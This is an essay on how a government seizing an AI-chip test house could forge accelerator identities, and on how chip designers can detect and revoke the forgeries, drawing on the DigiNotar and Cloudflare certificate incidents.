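Suppose an operator certifies 500 accelerators on 1 March, and the government takes control of the test house on 1 June. Identities forged after 1 June don't affect the 500 chips, and they can't pass the operator's checks unless the operator certifies them too. Even if the test house had copied the factory's secrets in January, clones made from them would fail those checks once the operator had added its own data to the genuine chips.

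But on 1 March the operator still relies on the vendor's certificate. If the plant had certified a decoy in February, the decoy would present a valid vendor certificate, sign the random number and receive the operator's endorsement. It would still look genuine after the designer discovered the forgery and cancelled the vendor certificate, unless the operator had recorded which vendor identity belonged to which chip. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* expects owners to keep this record for that reason. The Open Compute Project says operators may use other evidence when they certify a device. A demanding calculation would expose a cheap decoy, and a close inspection of the hardware might too.

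Re-certification therefore protects against an order to the factory only if the order comes after delivery. The operator's own government can defeat it at any time by ordering the operator to certify something false. This is a risk for the hospital that rents a GPU, because it would be relying on the operator instead of the chip's designer. The draft would also let a tenant issue its own certificate. An export auditor gains nothing from the operator's certificate, because the operator is the party under inspection.

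Running a CA costs money. Several sections of the draft, including the details of installing the certificate, are still marked "TODO", and revocation is outside its scope.

### Contracts, statements and staff rules

European privacy regulators have faced a similar problem with personal data sent to countries with intrusive surveillance laws. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, advises companies on extra protections. It concluded that contracts and internal rules alone generally don't stop public authorities from getting the data, and that promises between companies can't bind a foreign government (EDPB, 2021). Faegre Drinker (2020), commenting on an earlier draft, noted that companies had hoped for effective non-technical measures, but the draft mainly offered encryption. One of the Board's examples divides data among several companies so that none can identify a person,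 much like splitting a signing key.

A contract can require the plant to tell the designer about any order. This works where the law permits disclosure, as it does under Singapore's police powers over documents and computers. It fails under Malaysia's Cybercrimes Bill or China's National Intelligence Law, because a plant will usually breach the contract rather than risk a criminal charge. A more useful clause would let the plant stop signing at any time without giving a reason or paying a penalty. The manager could then stop without revealing the order, although officials who wanted forged certificates might order the plant to resume.

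Some companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, so that its disappearance alerts readers. In 2016 Reddit, the American discussion site, published a transparency report without the statement that had appeared a year earlier. Readers could tell that something had probably changed, but not what. The EDPB tells companies to check whether a country's law forbids them to reveal the absence of requests as well as their existence. Australia banned both kinds of disclosure in 2015 for one type of warrant concerning journalists. In China, a manager who received a secret order would have to keep publishing a false statement or risk punishment for revealing a state secret. A statement from Suzhou is therefore very weak evidence that no order exists. A statement from Arizona is stronger evidence, because an American company could argue in court that an order to keep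 publishing a false statement was compelled speech.

Staff with standing instructions to shut down signing may be obstructing an investigation or destroying evidence if they erase the CA's key after officials arrive. An automatic shutdown is safer. In OpenTitan's design, a cloud service authenticates the factory's signing equipment before sending it the secrets it needs, and a designer could make that permission expire every day. Signing would then stop unless the designer renewed it, and nobody at the plant would need to disobey or disclose anything. This works even if the staff are bound to secrecy, and it works well if officials visibly seize the plant. It does nothing if the staff secretly cooperate and everything looks normal, because the designer will keep renewing the permission.

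Requiring two people to approve each change to the provisioning software stops a single recruited engineer, but not a government that can order both of them to comply. Requiring one of the two to work for the designer abroad is a much stronger safeguard, because the plant's government can't easily reach that person. Placing the designer's employee inside the plant is weaker, because local secrecy law would apply there too and the employee could talk freely only after leaving the country.

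### The same order against two designs

Suppose a government secretly controls a test house for 90 days, and everyone there obeys. It tests 1,000 chips a day, and 2% fail. In both designs, the chips make their own keys.

In design A, a certificate authority at the plant signs using a hardware security module with no quota. In design B, the plant sends requests to signers in Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, and two of the three must approve. The signers verify each chip's check value, sign once per chip and accept only chips on a list that the foundry sends them directly. The root key is split in the same way.

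| What the government wants | A: signing at the test house | B: signing abroad by quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Clones of genuine chips | None, since the keys stay in the chips | None, for the same reason |
| The CA's signing key | Use of the HSM, but probably not a copy of the key | Nothing, since no part of the key is there |
| Forged identities for decoys | As many as it likes | None without the secret behind the check value; up to 1,800 with it |
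| Certificates for extra dies from the foundry | One for every die it can get | None, since the dies aren't on the list |
| Certificates for good chips recorded as scrap | One for each chip | One for each chip, but the scrap rate rises |
| More identities after day 90 | Yes, if it kept the HSM and the passwords, until customers reject that CA | None |

The figure of 1,800 is 2% of the 90,000 chips tested in the period. A plant that knew the secret could give decoys the identifiers of chips that had failed, without changing the reported scrap rate. Diverting the same number of working chips would double that rate to 4%, which the designer might notice. Design B also leaves a record of every request in the signers' countries, where the plant's government can't erase it.

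Most of B's advantage over this government comes from moving the signing abroad, so a single CA in Canada would achieve nearly the same result. The second signature protects against the signers' own governments. A designer worried only about Beijing might reasonably decide that a quorum isn't worth the extra delay and expense. A foreign buyer worried about Washington has more reason to want one, but a quorum for certificates won't help if an American designer can still sign altered firmware on its own.

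## How forged identities would be noticed and what to do then

A hospital can't tell from one rented GPU alone whether its identity is forged or cloned. Somebody has to compare the identity with other evidence, such as where else it has appeared or how many chips the factory really made. Each comparison misses some cases, and a state that knows which comparisons the designer makes can plan around them.

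### One identity in two places

The most useful sign of forgery is that devices in two places reply under the same identity at once, because this has no innocent explanation. Suppose a server in Frankfurt and another in Kuala Lumpur challenge the same GPU identity within a minute, and each gets a correctly signed reply in 5 milliseconds. A signal can travel at most 1,500 km in that time, and it has to go there and back, so each device is within 750 km of its server. The cities are about 10,000 km apart, so two devices must hold the same key.

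Without the timing, the evidence is weaker, because a hospital in Hamburg and a bank in Singapore might rent the same GPU on the same day. Their requests would come from two countries even though only one chip exists.

Nvidia is in the best position to look for duplicates. Its online attestation service checks reports from many customers, and Intel's verification service also forwards GPU evidence to it. Each result includes an identifier for the device, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. Whether Nvidia searches those results for duplicates isn't public. A customer that verifies reports on its own machine sends Nvidia much less data, and one that keeps its machines off the internet sends none.

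DigiNotar, the hacked Dutch web CA, had a similar sign in its own records. The security firm Fox-IT's final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that DigiNotar had received requests about one forged Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The requests rose quickly from 4 August, according to the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). DigiNotar cancelled the certificate on 29 August.

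Looking for duplicate keys can expose cloned chips, but it won't expose forged identities if the forger gives each device its own key. It also exposes a clone only if both copies respond to identity checks, and a smuggled GPU abroad may never have to.

### Counting chips and certificates

Counting certificates reveals forged identities, because each one needs an extra certificate. Suppose a test house reports 16,000 good chips, but its facility CA has issued 16,150 certificates. Then 150 certificates are unexplained.

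Extra certificates may have an honest explanation. If a station fails while writing a certificate into a chip, the certificate authority (CA) may sign a second one for the same chip. Both would contain the same public key, so the designer should count distinct keys instead of certificates. If 120 of 150 extra certificates repeat a key, only 30 still need explaining.

A plant under orders wouldn't leave the gap in its books. It could report 150 more good chips, or delete 150 certificate records, and its own figures would then agree. Only a count from outside the government's reach would still differ:

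| What the plant does | Good chips reported | Certificates recorded | Count from abroad that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its records alone | 16,000 | 16,150 | None needed |
| Invents 150 good chips | 16,150 | 16,150 | The board maker received 16,000 |
| Deletes 150 certificate records | 16,000 | 16,000 | A CA or log abroad recorded 16,150 |

The last row is the most likely, because the intruder at DigiNotar did much the same. Prins reported that DigiNotar's records didn't contain the forged Google certificate's serial number. The logs were on servers the intruder controlled, and he had tampered with them, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing.

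The 150 certificates might instead be in working chips that the plant recorded as scrap. The designer could ask the plant to send its 4,000 rejects abroad, and would receive only 3,850 unless the plant added other dead dies to make up the difference. If the foundry and the test house are under the same government, that government can order both to change their figures, so the designer needs a count from a third country.

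No count reveals clones, because a clone uses a certificate that the CA issued honestly.

### Sales records and physical samples

A designer can also compare every identity it sees with a list of the chips it has sold. An identity missing from the list is probably forged, or belongs to a chip that left the factory unrecorded. This check would miss clones, since their identities are on the list. The designer has to build the list from delivery records, because a copy of the plant's file of public keys would include the forged ones.

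*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates a registry of advanced chips as feasible in the near term and compares it to nuclear material accounting. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made logic chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres, which makes a registry easier to enforce. But a registry only exposes a forged identity if somebody looks it up, so a forgery in a data centre that no auditor visits would go unnoticed.

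Inspectors can open machines and check what is inside. This exposes any cheap decoy, whether its identity is forged or cloned. It doesn't expose a genuine GPU that has a forged certificate or whose key somebody has copied, because that GPU looks like any other.

Inspection is slow, so inspectors would have to take samples. If 1 device in 200 is a decoy, a random sample of about 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one (the chance of missing them all is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%). Inspectors must choose the sample themselves from the identities that have answered checks, because an operator who chooses which racks to open will choose racks without decoys. Inspectors can find decoys more efficiently by starting with identities that already look odd, such as those missing from the sales list.

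### Public logs of certificates

Website owners once had the same problem with hidden certificates, and their solution is a set of public logs called Certificate Transparency. Before a web CA issues a certificate, it sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, and the CA includes the receipts in the final certificate. Browsers reject certificates that don't follow the rules. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* reports that 16 CAs issued such certificates in one week while moving to new kinds of log.

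A log keeper can't easily change old entries. The log takes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint is left, so changing any old entry would change that last fingerprint. To prove that one certificate is among 400,000, the log keeper has to supply only about 19 fingerprints, from which the checker can recalculate the last one.

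*Certificate Transparency with Enhancements and Short Proofs* (2017) explains that the checker rejects a false certificate if the CA hasn't logged it, and the website's owner can see it if the CA has. Both protections assume that the log keeper isn't working with the CA. A dishonest log keeper could also show different histories to different readers, a problem that *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) discusses for logs of hardware tests. The usual defence is for independent witnesses to sign the log's latest fingerprint. For chips, the witnesses should be in different countries.

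A log of chip certificates would give the designer the outside count it needs, because the plant couldn't issue 150 usable certificates without adding 150 entries. It would also expose backdating, since a certificate issued this week but dated last year would have a log entry from this week. If a government compelled the designer to forge identities, the log would make that harder to hide, because false certificates from a new CA in California would have to appear there too.

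The log would be less useful to outsiders than the web's certificate logs. A bank can recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it ordered, but nobody outside the chip designer knows which public keys belong to real chips, so an outsider could only compare totals. The log also would not help against clones, and it would work only if the customer's software requires the receipts.

Someone also has to check the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA, Fina, issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a lookup service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders in September, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The certificates were in the public logs, but Red Hot Cyber reported that Cloudflare hadn't been checking the logs regularly.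 Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

Chip designers would probably object to the information a log reveals. *Atlas* (Goutam, Chowdhury and Rahmati, 2026), a proposal to give web certificates to household and industrial devices, notes that public logs can expose a manufacturer's inventory. In Nvidia's case, investors could estimate a quarter's sales before the company reported them, and foreign governments could see how much each plant produces. One remedy is to log extra certificates as decoys. But unless an auditor knew which entries were decoys, the count would no longer reveal 150 forged entries among thousands of deliberate ones. A log open only to auditors and witnesses in several countries would keep most of the benefit and hide the totals from competitors.

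### What it costs to cancel a certificate authority

A designer that knows a plant has forged identities can revoke certificates. Nvidia has run a service for checking whether certificates are revoked since July 2023, when it covered the H100, and added its switches in August 2024, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. The customer's software sends the service a certificate's serial number and the name of the certificate authority that issued it. The service replies with a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

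The sample answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, so software that reuses old answers could keep accepting a cancelled identity for up to a day. A random number in the request prevents this reuse, as it does for attestation reports.

The software checks each certificate in the chain, so cancelling a facility CA makes every chip it certified fail the check. If a facility CA had certified 400,000 chips, 2,000 of them forged, cancelling it would stop all the forgeries but also make 398,000 genuine chips fail, or 199 for each forgery.

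Those chips would still do calculations, and a data centre that never checks identities wouldn't notice the problem. But the hospital would have to stop sending patient records to them. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a customer who finds a revoked certificate in a GPU's chain stop using the GPU and get a replacement. Replacing 398,000 accelerators could take many months of a plant's output. A failed check would also no longer help export auditors identify smuggled chips.

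DigiNotar's customers lost valid certificates in 2011 because of forged ones. Fox-IT couldn't rule out further forgeries, so the industry's standards required cancelling every certificate the affected CAs had issued. After the Dutch government decided to drop the company, some local councillors couldn't log in to their webmail that weekend, according to Virus Bulletin's *Iranians spied on using rogue DigiNotar certificates* (2011). Websites could buy new certificates elsewhere within days, but a chip's owner can't get a new factory certificate from another company.

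### Narrower remedies

To compare the alternatives, suppose the CA signed 10,000 certificates a week for 40 weeks, and the state took control at the end of week 36 and had it sign 2,000 forgeries. The forgeries are then all among the last 40,000 certificates.

| Remedy | Honest chips that fail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the facility CA | 398,000 | The cost |
| Cancel only the forged certificates | None | The designer must identify all 2,000 |
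| Reject everything signed after week 36 | 38,000 | Backdated certificates |
| Accept only chips on a known-good list | About 4,000, if 1% of records are missing | The list may contain forgeries |
| Re-certify chips in place | 398,000 at first, then fewer each week | Slow, and no help if the plant copied keys |

A careful forger can make it impossible to cancel only the forgeries. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that DigiNotar's software might have produced forgeries with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine certificates, differing only in the public key. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* pointed out that a standard status request doesn't include that key. The service would therefore give the same answer for both certificates, and cancelling one would cancel the other.

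A cut-off date spares everything the plant made while the designer trusted it. Nexperia's week-42 warning was this kind of cut-off and was just as vulnerable to backdating. The designer can avoid relying on dates by giving the plant a new CA every week and destroying the old CA's key. It would then cancel the last four CAs, which would invalidate the same number of honest chips, 38,000, and the new managers couldn't sign anything in the name of an earlier CA. Nvidia hasn't published how often it replaces its facility CAs.

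With a known-good list, the service rejects any chip that isn't listed. DigiNotar switched to this approach on 1 September 2011. Until then its status service, following the standard of the time, had answered "good" for serial numbers DigiNotar had never issued. Prins reports that Fox-IT's investigation led to the service answering "revoked" for every unknown number. Nvidia's attestation service already treats "unknown" as an error, which is the right start. A known-good list for chips should contain public keys as well as serial numbers, and should be compiled from the foundry's and customers' records.

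Re-certification in place gives an honest chip a new certificate for its existing key. On Nvidia's network cards, the new certificate could go into a spare slot. For GPUs, Nvidia might not need to change anything on the chip, since a checker can fetch the device certificate from Nvidia's online identity service.

Deciding which chips should get a new certificate is harder than issuing one. A forged identity can pass a signing challenge as well as a genuine one, so the designer needs either a reliable list of genuine chips or to inspect each chip in person. At ten minutes a chip, inspecting 398,000 chips would take about 33 years of one person's working time. A company of Nvidia's size might be able to afford that, but customers would have to let its staff into their data centres.

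If the plant injected keys and kept copies, none of these remedies would make the affected chips trustworthy. The designer would have to reject the chips or give them new secrets, as a buyer can do by adding its own data to a Caliptra chip.

A designer would probably do best to apply a cut-off immediately and add a known-good list as its records come together. It should cancel the whole CA only if it can't establish when the plant's staff lost control, or if nobody abroad kept a count.

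### The first days

DigiNotar lost nearly six weeks by keeping quiet about its breach. A chip designer should settle in advance who may act without waiting for proof. The first week might go like this:

1. **Decide, within hours.** One named security officer, working outside the plant's country, has authority to suspend the plant's CA. A deputy in another country has the same authority. A visible seizure is reason enough, and so is losing contact with the plant for a day.
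2. **Stop signing and save the evidence, on the first day.** A CA abroad refuses the plant's requests. If the CA is inside the plant, the designer stops renewing its permission to sign. Staff abroad copy the certificate records and the foundry's counts before anyone can change them.
3. **Put recent certificates on hold, also on the first day.** The hold covers everything since the last date that an outside count supports. Unlike other revocations, a hold is reversible, so it suits a suspicion. Nvidia's attestation software has a separate warning for certificates on hold.
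4. **Tell the people who rely on the identities, by the second day.** The operators of checking services come first, then customers who send confidential data, then export officials. A public notice should name the CA and the exact cut-off date.
5. **Stop chips in transit.** The carrier's records, not the plant's, show which chips left before the cut-off, and those can go on to customers if their seals are intact. Chips that left later wait in a warehouse in another country until the designer has inspected and re-certified them. If the plant injected their keys, the designer can sell them only for work that doesn't depend on identity.
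6. **Replace the hold with a lasting remedy, by the end of the week.** The designer chooses a cut-off or a list and releases the honest chips.

An outsider may be the first to notice a forged identity, for example when a cloud company finds the same identity on two machines. Nvidia's device-identity site has a page for reporting a compromise (NVIDIA, 2023), and Nvidia asks server makers to contact their program manager. Telling only the CA that issued the certificate isn't enough. When Cloudflare confirmed the false certificates for 1.1.1.1, it contacted Fina, which had issued them, as well as Microsoft and the body that supervises Fina, according to a Cloudflare engineer's post in *Incident Report* (2025).

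If the designer suspects a secret order, it shouldn't begin by asking the plant's staff. Asking would warn the officials, and an honest answer could put an engineer in prison. The designer can first compare its counts from outside the plant and describe the hold as a technical precaution. It can also have a sample of recent chips sent to another country on the pretext of a routine quality check, though a plant that expects such samples will send good ones.

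Customers can reject a suspect certificate authority (CA) without waiting for the chip designer to act. For example, a hospital whose software checks which CA signed a GPU's certificate can stop accepting that CA the same afternoon and rent GPUs from another site. This matters most if the designer has been ordered to keep the CA in use.

If the plant returns to its owner, the designer should still retire the plant's signing keys. Fina assured Cloudflare that it had destroyed the private keys for the 12 false certificates. Cloudflare said it could not verify this and had to assume that the keys existed outside its control, Red Hot Cyber reported. A plant that has spent three months under government control can offer no better assurance about its own keys.
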